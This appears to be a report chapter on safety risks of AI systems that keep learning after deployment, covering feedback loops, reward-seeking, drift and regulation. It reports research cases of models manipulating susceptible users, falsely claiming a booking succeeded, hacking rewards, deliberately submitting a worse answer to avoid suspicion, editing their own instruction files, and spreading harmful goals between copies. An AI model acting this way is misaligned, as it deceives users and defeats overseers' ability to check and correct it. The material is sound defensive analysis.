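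A stable prediction can be accurate and still leave everyone worse off. When the bank predicts a 20% chance of default, its forecast is exactly right, but twice as many people default as would if it had predicted 0%. The average squared error is also higher, at 0.16 instead of 0.10, because defaults are easier to predict when they are rarer.

A learner that took its own influence into account would therefore predict 0% here, which happens to help the borrowers. In a riskier group, where the true default rate is 40% plus half the prediction, the stable prediction is 80%. But the same learner would minimise its error by predicting 100%. This harms more borrowers, since 90% of them then default, but it makes their behaviour easier to predict.

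*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner will act on an incentive to change its own inputs. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can make better predictions by learning a reader's tastes or by narrowing them, and its designers normally want only the first.

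Ordinary retraining doesn't reward a system for changing its data, because it treats each new batch as given. That is why the bank stops at 20%. Krueger and colleagues found that a second layer of learning can restore the incentive to change the data. In their test, an agent could give up some reward now to get more at the next step. The agent's discount factor was 0, so only the immediate reward was supposed to count. When the researchers trained several agents side by side and repeatedly copied the most successful ones, the agents learned to give up immediate reward anyway.

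A company could create the same incentive without noticing if it ran several versions of an assistant, each learning only from the user's next click, and kept the version with the most clicks after a month. This choice favours any version that has made its users click more, including by changing their habits. Behdin and colleagues link performative prediction to the changes that deployed agents cause in their own environments, and say it needs further study in applied reinforcement learning.

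### The luckiest of twenty

Suppose engineers train 20 versions of the cup arm's policy, each with a true success rate of 80%, and test each on 50 cups. The best of the 20 will score about 90% on average, and the engineers may mistake this for a real improvement. If they test that version on another 50 cups, it will score 80% on average.

This problem gets worse with frequent updates. A company that compares 100 changes that have no effect with the current version, and accepts a 5% chance of error each time, should expect about five of them to look different by chance. Retesting with enough fresh data corrects errors caused by luck, though not those caused by a poor proxy, so it works well against luck when attempts take little time or money.

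### The 2% of users who could be misled

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models such as Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users. Approval was a poor proxy, and the models could influence the users who gave it. The models acted as a kind of therapist, booked travel and other services, advised people about risky choices and answered political questions. Other language models played the users and estimated how highly each user would rate the conversation. Each round of training made behaviour from the best-rated conversations more likely and behaviour from the worst-rated ones less likely.

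The models learned to say what earned approval. A booking assistant claimed that a failed booking had succeeded, and other models encouraged users' harmful habits. In a further test, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, and the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest properly.

Such targeting is hard to find with random checks. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often missed the problem. The researchers tried adding safety training and having another model remove bad conversations from the training data. These measures helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

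The numbers come from small models from 2024 and simulated people, who may be easier or harder to manipulate than real ones. The simulated homework experiment with OpenClaw-RL has the same limitation. The selection mechanism should still carry over to deployment, because it requires only that users differ, that the model can tell them apart, and that training rewards approval. All three conditions can hold when a model learns from live ratings.

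### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that ChatGPT's stored memories of users could make the flattery worse in some cases.

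The checks before release did not measure flattery directly. Automated test results looked good, and users who tried the new version in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI trained this version of ChatGPT on a batch of ratings it had already collected, then released it with fixed weights, so the model was not learning live. But the same ratings could push a continual learner toward flattery too. Faster learning would not have corrected the error by itself, because the flattery was earning approval. People had to notice the problem by means other than the ratings.

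### Models that side with the grader

When a grader rewards the behaviour developers intended, a model that pursues high grades behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing the two. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking is different because it can happen without any consideration of the grader, as when a model skips difficult tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

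The researchers made two copies of a model and gave them opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated:

grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f and users do not − rate of f when users prefer f and the grader does not

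If the first copy uses style f in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. The researchers trained the beliefs into the weights because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test and respond accordingly.

They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

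The main experiment used several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, even though it needed the tool to complete the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

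| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded completion changed little. It kept the promise in most cases when told that the grader rewarded honesty, which shows that its honesty depended on which behaviour it expected to be rewarded.

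Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a small attempt to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result.

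Neither study tested a model that learns in deployment. The o3 result is most relevant to systems that, like Composer, train on live use by reinforcement learning. In these systems the user often supplies the grade, so there is less conflict between grader and user. A conflict remains when people approve of something they would reject if they knew more, such as a report that a booking succeeded when it was never made. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a reward-seeking model may score well on safety tests because it treats them as another grader.

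### How a habit spreads through training

A simple calculation helps to explain why training might favour reward-seeking. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how a behaviour spreads in GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same prompt:

change in log-weight per batch = κη × f × A

Here f is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, A is the average advantage of those attempts, and κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up. The log-weight is the logarithm of the relative weight that the policy gives the behaviour. A behaviour that appears in 40% of attempts and has an advantage of 0.1 gets an initial push of 0.04κη, twice as much as one that appears in 2% of attempts and has an advantage of 1. If the rarer behaviour keeps its advantage, its push grows as it spreads.

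In the report, the two numbers together predicted changes in behaviour better than starting frequency alone. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point about a model's motives. It compares the process to Bayesian updating, in which the result depends on both the starting probability and the evidence.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues developed a more general account called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes mathematically which training pressures make a trait more common, and they tested it on several models and training set-ups. A separate toy model, in *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough variety, reward-seeking prevailed in that model even when it was very rare at the start.

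The formula for GRPO shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a trick and a habit each appear in 10% of attempts. The trick exploits a bug in one environment, where it has an advantage of 0.5, and makes no difference elsewhere. The habit is to work out what the grader rewards, which has an advantage of 0.1 everywhere. If all training is in the environment with the bug, it reinforces the trick five times as strongly as the habit. If training is spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick's average advantage falls to 0.005, and the habit is reinforced 20 times as strongly as the trick.

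A general assistant in live use meets millions of different tasks, which is about as varied as training can be. The one thing many of these tasks share is a person who may rate the answer, so a habit of pleasing the rater should spread across tasks more easily than a trick that works on only one. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on a deployed learner. If ratings closely track real help, the same process would also spread helpful habits.

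### Checking what was rewarded

A delayed measure, such as whether code still works after a month, gives faults time to appear. But a company that updates its model every five hours would release 144 versions in that month and would struggle to tell which one caused a change in the measure. Delayed measures are therefore more useful for deciding whether to keep or undo a series of updates than for training each version.

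An independent measure is one that the agent does not learn from. For instance, Lyft's matching system learned from fares, and the company checked it against cancellations and riders' ratings. Such a measure can expose a poor proxy, but it loses some of its independence if the company keeps choosing the versions that score best on it. Those versions will include some that were lucky and some that benefit from the measure's flaws. Companies can limit this by reserving some measures for occasional checks. Preventing tampering depends mainly on denying the agent access to whatever produces the score.

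Held-out users are people whose responses never enter the training data and who, ideally, have not used the system before. If long-standing users rate the same answers much higher than new users do, either the agent has changed their judgement or its critics have left. Krueger and colleagues proposed a related remedy, which moves each learner between groups of users so that it does not benefit from changes it caused. In their experiments, this reduced the learner's incentive to cause such changes. Moving learners would work less well in a city-wide ride market, where the system affects everyone. A small held-out group could also still miss the susceptible 2%.

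The most direct check is to look at what the training rewarded. Reading random conversations is a weak way to do this, so auditors should also read the conversations with the highest rewards and compare rewards across different kinds of user. This could reveal that a model gets unusual approval by agreeing with people in distress. But checking high scores won't catch every hack. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious.

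In their summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking at several points during training, not only after release. For a system that trains on live use, this would mean repeating the test as updates accumulate. The test requires fine-tuning two copies of the model on millions of words, so running it every five hours would be impractical.

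An audit that takes less work could use the formula for how habits spread. Before each update, the company could label a sample of the new data for habits such as flattery, needless questions or claims of success without evidence, then calculate each habit's frequency and average advantage. If flattery appears in 5% of answers and its average advantage is positive, the update will probably make it more common, and the company can correct the reward before updating. The audit covers only the habits that somebody has thought to label, and detecting manipulation aimed at a few users may require a much larger sample.

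## Changes in behaviour after a system has been tested

Drift is the gradual change in a learning system's behaviour away from that of the version its developers tested. A company can check every update for flattery and still, after a few months, be running a system quite unlike the one it tested. Test results describe a frozen model until the next release, because people use the same weights that testers examined, but they describe only the starting version of a model that keeps learning.

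This matters most for behaviour that training added for safety, such as refusing to write malware. Refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other skills, so catastrophic forgetting can erode them too.

### A coding assistant that learns to stop refusing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before its release, testers ask it for malware, and it refuses. After release, it keeps learning from users' reactions. Some users object to a refusal, saying they are security professionals who need the code for an authorised test of their own systems. Most of them are telling the truth, and they are pleased when CodeBot gives in, so it learns to give in more often.

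Suppose 100 users push back, 95 of them legitimate and five of them criminals. If each satisfied user is worth one point, CodeBot earns 100 points by giving in to everybody, including the criminals. If each crime does 50 points of harm, the true result is 95 − 5 × 50 = −155. The outcome signal leaves out the victims' losses because the victims are not CodeBot's users.

The essay also imagines that CodeBot could learn hacking techniques from researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, which would make the original test of its abilities out of date. It could also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and respond to them more cautiously. The whole scenario is a thought experiment, but each step resembles behaviour that researchers have observed separately, such as models learning to say whatever earns approval.

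### A week-long test and a five-hour update

Cursor can produce a new version of Composer every five hours. At that rate, if an outside laboratory spent a week testing one version, users would have a version 33 updates newer by the time the laboratory delivered its report. If Cursor relied on the report for another 30 days, the gap would grow to 177 updates.

The number of updates does not show how much the behaviour has changed, since a single bad update may change it more than 33 small ones. But small changes are hard to detect. Suppose CodeBot refuses 95% of dangerous requests and each update lowers that by 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 test requests, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference between two versions by about one point. Comparing each version with the previous one would therefore miss nearly all of these declines, even though 33 updates would lower the refusal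 rate to 91.7%. Comparing each version with the one that the laboratory tested would usually reveal the decline.

### Agents that became less safe as they improved

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of decline in agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the fixed sequence of steps an agent follows). They call harmful drift "misevolution".

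To study changes to the weights, researchers tested models that invent their own coding problems and train on the solutions. All of these models became less safe, even where the problems contained nothing harmful. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. After self-training, one model with 7 billion parameters gave safe responses 59.5% of the time. A short round of safety training raised this to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Another model, which operates a computer, avoided phishing sites before its self-training but clicked on them afterwards.

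An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder work through a set of ordinary software problems three times and save the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the comparison was with an empty memory, the change could be due to the lessons themselves or to having more text about coding in the context. When the agent was told to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, it refused 66.9% of requests.

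Memory can also cause a sudden change. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and saved the experience. By round 60 it was handing out refunds because they had earned good ratings. This is a small case of reward hacking that a test in round 50 would not have detected.

The researchers tested the tools that agents make by giving them an ordinary task for which they might write a small program, then a similar task in which that program could be dangerous. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks archive files, then use it on an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models and 25 such pairs of tasks, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. GPT-4o had the highest rate, the often-quoted 76%. In a separate test, agents had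 to judge software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, and the best model rejected only 7.28% of them. This is weaker evidence of drift, because a model that does not learn after deployment may also judge other people's code poorly.

The workflow result has a simple explanation. An automatic search for a better way to solve coding problems settled on making three separate attempts and choosing among them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the attempts are independent, the chance that all three are refusals is:

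0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

The selection step tended to select the more detailed answer, and refusals contain little detail. Asking three times and discarding refusals would be expected to produce almost all of the decline in refusals, without any change to the model. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

### Later tests and what they add

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. It continues a series from Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of Shao's co-authors work, so it is probably not an independent check. The memory test used 40 prepared cases, ten in each of four fields, in which the agent's past experience favoured a harmful shortcut. In the customer-service cases, GPT-5.2 responded unsafely 0% of the time without the memory and 100% with it, and nine other models reached at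 least 90% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four fields, but in the tool test it reused a stored tool unsafely in 40% of cases.

The researchers prepared the memories, so these percentages measure how agents respond to a biased memory, not how often an agent would acquire one while working.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, studied how feedback makes a bad memory worse. They gave nine models a mixture of correct and misleading notes, then posed three rounds of related problems and saved each response as a new note. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, the average share of unsafe responses rose from 71.6% in the first round to 87.8% in the third. Without that feedback, it rose from 75.9% to 80.1%. But the later rounds seem to have been harder in themselves. On tasks with tools, Qwen3-32B's share of unsafe responses rose from 78.3%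 to 89.2% even with no memory. The third-round difference between the results with and without feedback, about eight percentage points, is therefore a better measure of the harm done by the feedback than the rise across rounds.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of persistence. It studied agents that turn completed tasks into written procedures, or skills. In one example, a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends a project's settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address. The user also asks the agent to save the script as the team's standard. Many tasks later, somebody requests the standard scripts for a new copy of the project, and the agent leaks the passwords again.

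The researchers ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks, alternating malicious tasks with related harmless ones. They erased everything between tasks except the agent's saved skills, and ended each sequence with three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them did harm in the new session. On average, harm occurred in 13.1% of the final tasks, compared with 1.5% when the earlier tasks had all been harmless. In two combinations studied more closely, most of the increase came from the first three malicious tasks, after which the rate of harm had risen from 16.0% to 35.3%. It reached 41.3% after nine.

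This result only appears to conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding that ordinary work made agents less safe, because the two groups measured different things. Shao and colleagues tested whether an agent would agree to harmful requests after learning from harmless ones, and it often did. Mao and colleagues tested whether an agent would do harm that nobody had requested, which rarely happened unless somebody had taught it to. For a company, ordinary use may be enough to weaken an agent's refusals, while harm to innocent users is more likely to start with a malicious or careless customer.

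### From changed behaviour to changed goals

An agent that grants too many refunds has learned a bad rule for one kind of situation. Some researchers worry that a system could change more deeply and start to pursue different goals across many situations. They have proposed three ways this could happen, and some have more evidence than others.

The best-supported explanation for how a system's behaviour could worsen after testing starts with uncurated training data. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward dishonesty. After release, the system learns from whatever tasks users give it, and some of these reward bad habits. People paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, and a sales agent that learns from its sales might similarly become more manipulative. Researchers have observed models learning to manipulate simulated users to gain their approval.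 Narrow training can also have wider effects, as when models fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code misbehaved in unrelated areas. It is still conjecture that a deployed system would acquire new general goals from ordinary work.

An agent might also reflect on its values and revise them. For example, it could notice that two of its principles conflict, adopt a simpler one that covers both, and save the conclusion. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization and gives the example of a person who moves from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. The result could be an improvement, such as greater concern for animals, or a disaster, such as a willingness to kill to end suffering. An ordinary chatbot loses such a conclusion when the conversation ends, but an agent with lasting memory could apply it in all its later work.

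The idea that an agent could reason its way to new values after testing is almost entirely conjecture. An agent may only ever reflect on its methods, or its original training may be strong enough to survive the reflection. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports the closest observation. Agents built on OpenClaw spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and some rewrote the file containing their own core instructions in response to what they read. More capable models did this more, and agents that began with strict security instructions mostly left the file alone. The experiment shows that some agents will edit their guiding instructions without being told to, but not that they reasoned their way to new values.

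Thirdly, a changed goal could spread from one copy of a model to others. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future. A rare situation, perhaps an unusually ambitious task, might lead one copy to adopt a harmful long-term goal. That copy would have a reason to spread the goal, because success would be more likely with more copies working towards it. It could leave messages in shared code or alter the memory files and instructions that other copies read. The model would not have to deceive its testers, since the goal might never appear in a test.

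The observed case is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time in 2025 often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research treats this as a trait that spread during deployment through posts the model could read. The behaviour was public, and it does not show that any copy of the model had a long-term goal. Deliberate, hidden spread remains conjecture. Redwood Research considered it quite unlikely with the models of the time because they were too unreliable and too poor at secret planning.

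Redwood Research also compared how companies treat this risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed it, but the documents for Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not. Anthropic was reassured mainly because Mythos could not plan and act secretly well enough. Redwood Research agreed, but pointed out that this reason will stop applying as models improve.

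### Bounded, readable and shared updates

The danger from drift depends a good deal on how the system is updated. The penalty in Physical Intelligence's RL token method is meant to limit how far updates can move the system from the tested version. Repeated training of all the weights has no such limit unless engineers add one.

A readable update, such as the coding agent's note about `make test`, lets a person see what the system has learned. If the same lesson is spread over a billion weights, engineers can measure its effects but can't easily find or remove it. Even a readable note needs careful review. For example, a note that customers give high ratings after refunds is true and looks harmless, but the agent may act on it in a harmful way. Reviewers also have to know where to look. OpenClaw agents stored what they learned in at least six places, including logs, program code and skill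 files.

The number of people a bad lesson affects depends on whether users share the assistant's memory. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 sessions a day and saves a harmful lesson in one session out of 10,000. If each user has a private memory, ten users a day get a faulty assistant, but if the memory is shared, all users may be exposed to ten new harmful lessons every day. Companies still have a strong reason to share memory, because it also makes a good correction available to everyone at once.

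One disadvantage of readable memory is that a text file is easier to copy than a set of weights, so a harmful personality stored in a file could spread more easily from agent to agent. The worst combination is still a shared update that nobody can read and nothing limits, because a harmful change could reach every user before anyone found it.

### Limits, logs and rollback

One remedy is to set a maximum distance between the current system and the tested one, and to repeat the tests when the system exceeds it. Choosing how to measure that distance is difficult. KL divergence predicts forgetting well, but its average over all requests can stay low even when the system's behaviour has changed dangerously in rare cases.

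Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and CodeBot goes from refusing 99% of these requests to refusing 1%. The divergence on a dangerous request is 0.99 × log 99 − 0.01 × log 99 ≈ 4.5, so the average over all requests rises by only 0.00045. If CodeBot instead starts giving short answers 60% of the time rather than 50%, the average rises by about 0.02, some 45 times as much. A single limit on the average would catch the harmless change in style but not the collapse in refusals, so a company needs separate limits for dangerous requests.

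Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself and saving versions that have passed safety tests. If something goes wrong, operators can return to the last good version. In the refund example, they could go back to round 50 and lose only ten rounds of learning. If Cursor discovered a fault after a week, it might have to undo 33 updates, including useful ones, or find the bad update in the log and repeat the training without it.

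Rollback restores an earlier version of the system, but it does not recover the money from the refunds or remove a lesson that other agents have copied. Even within the system, it removes the lesson only if it covers the place where the lesson is stored. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a safeguard may block a dangerous action but leave the faulty memory that led to it, so the agent may try again. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with tools, where a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the collection for every later version. The survey calls this irreversible, which is too strong if the operators keep records and can delete the tool.

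Mao and colleagues tested such a clean-up on OpenClaw. Their method, SafeEvolve, uses one model to look for unsafe steps in each new skill and another to delete them. SafeEvolve also retires skills that later lead to harm. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, checks that a repaired skill still works. The table compares both versions with two existing security programs and with a version of SafeEvolve that uses only information about whether skills are useful.

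| Safeguard | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Checks for usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Each figure comes from 150 tasks, so the three lowest rates of harm correspond to six, seven and eight tasks and are practically the same. SecureClaw achieved its rate without making the agent less useful. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that agents retrieved unsafe skills in 8.7% of tasks, compared with 24.7% under SecureClaw. This leaves fewer bad procedures that could cause harm later.

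### Testing again, and training again

Repeating the safety tests after every update would solve the problem of timing, but Chan writes in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current tests cost too much to run all the time. Chan adds that a system given the same tests repeatedly may adapt to them, especially if it learns from its test results. Operators can reduce this risk by switching off learning during tests and writing new questions, which adds to the cost.

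Chan suggests some checks that need fewer resources. A small program that reads a model's internal activity can detect harmful requests about as well as a separate language model, using far less computing power. Metamorphic testing checks whether a system responds consistently to related situations. Traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but in either year a self-driving car should obey them in the same way by day and by night. Testers can compare the two responses without an up-to-date list of right answers. Consistency is not enough, though, because a car that ran red lights at all hours would pass. Chan notes that these methods have not been tried on systems that keep learning and would probably not suffice.

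The Oxford essay proposes looking inside the model for the mechanisms that produce refusals. If researchers knew 50 internal features that implement refusal, they could check them after every batch of updates and perhaps notice damage before the behaviour changed. Current methods find such features in a fixed model, and researchers don't yet have mature ways of tracking them through further training.

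Companies could also repeat the training that gave the model its values and manner, often called character training. A system like Composer might receive a little of it before each release. Shao and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would not be enough, since a small amount recovered only 3.25 percentage points. Chan adds that the full process is too large and expensive to repeat often. Mixing safety examples into every update might prevent some of the loss, much as replay protects other skills, but companies would still have to measure whether it worked.

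### Frozen systems also go out of date

A safety test can become outdated because the system changes or because the conditions around it do, so even a frozen system may not stay safe. For example, a coding assistant frozen in January will keep recommending a library after a serious security flaw is found in it in March. The assistant's behaviour is the same as on the day of the test, but following its advice has become dangerous. Similarly, a self-driving car with fixed rules may break a traffic law passed after its release.

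The argument is sound, but it rests mostly on examples like these. The experiment with the rusting pendulum measured only the decline in a frozen policy's performance in a simulation. Researchers have measured much less about how quickly frozen assistants become unsafe than about how learning ones do, so it is hard to say which danger grows faster.

Learning can also make a system safer. The researchers took the instructions that one OpenClaw agent had rewritten for itself by the end of its two days on Moltbook, gave them to four models, and tried 30 attacks on each that hid commands in web pages. The share of successful attacks fell from 53.3% to 33.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 23.3% to 13.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For each of the other two models, one fewer attack succeeded. The agents had been reading unusually good advice, as about a third of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. Posts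 praising reckless agents might have had the opposite effect.

Deliberate correction also helps. When Xie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro web search and a tool for correcting its own notes, its rate of unsafe answers to questions seeking advice fell from 80% to 30% in the third round, even with the biased feedback. Training on past attacks also made agents safer in the CLaaS experiments.

An agent's behaviour can still change when its weights are frozen. The agent that stopped refusing almost half of the malicious requests had the same weights throughout. A company that wants a system to stay as tested also has to freeze its memory, tools and workflow, which gives up most of the benefits of learning. To find out whether learning helps, the company could keep the tested version running for some users, or alternate between the tested and learning versions as Lyft did with its matching systems,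 and compare their usefulness and safety.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators faced this problem early, because a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device normally has to apply for approval again. In December 2022, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025.

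According to the guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. For instance, the maker of software that detects irregular heartbeats might plan to retrain it on data from new sensors, and promise to release the new version only if it still finds 95% of cases in a set of recordings reserved for testing. The plan can cover updates that the software makes automatically, but not a new medical purpose. Manufacturers can only list changes they can foresee, so these plans suit scheduled retraining better than open-ended learning.

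The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or decide who gets credit. These systems must pass an assessment before they are sold, and another if they are substantially modified. If a system continues to learn after its sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documents for the first assessment. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to take measures against any loops that remain. The rule would apply, for example, if a bank's system set high interest rates that caused borrowers to default, and then learned from those defaults to predict more of them.

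When the Act was adopted in 2024, these duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

A general coding assistant would usually fall outside both sets of rules. If a high-risk system drifted as CodeBot does, no plan would cover the change. Under the AI Act, the change could count as a substantial modification if the system no longer met the law's requirements. The provider would then need a new assessment, but it would first have to notice the change.
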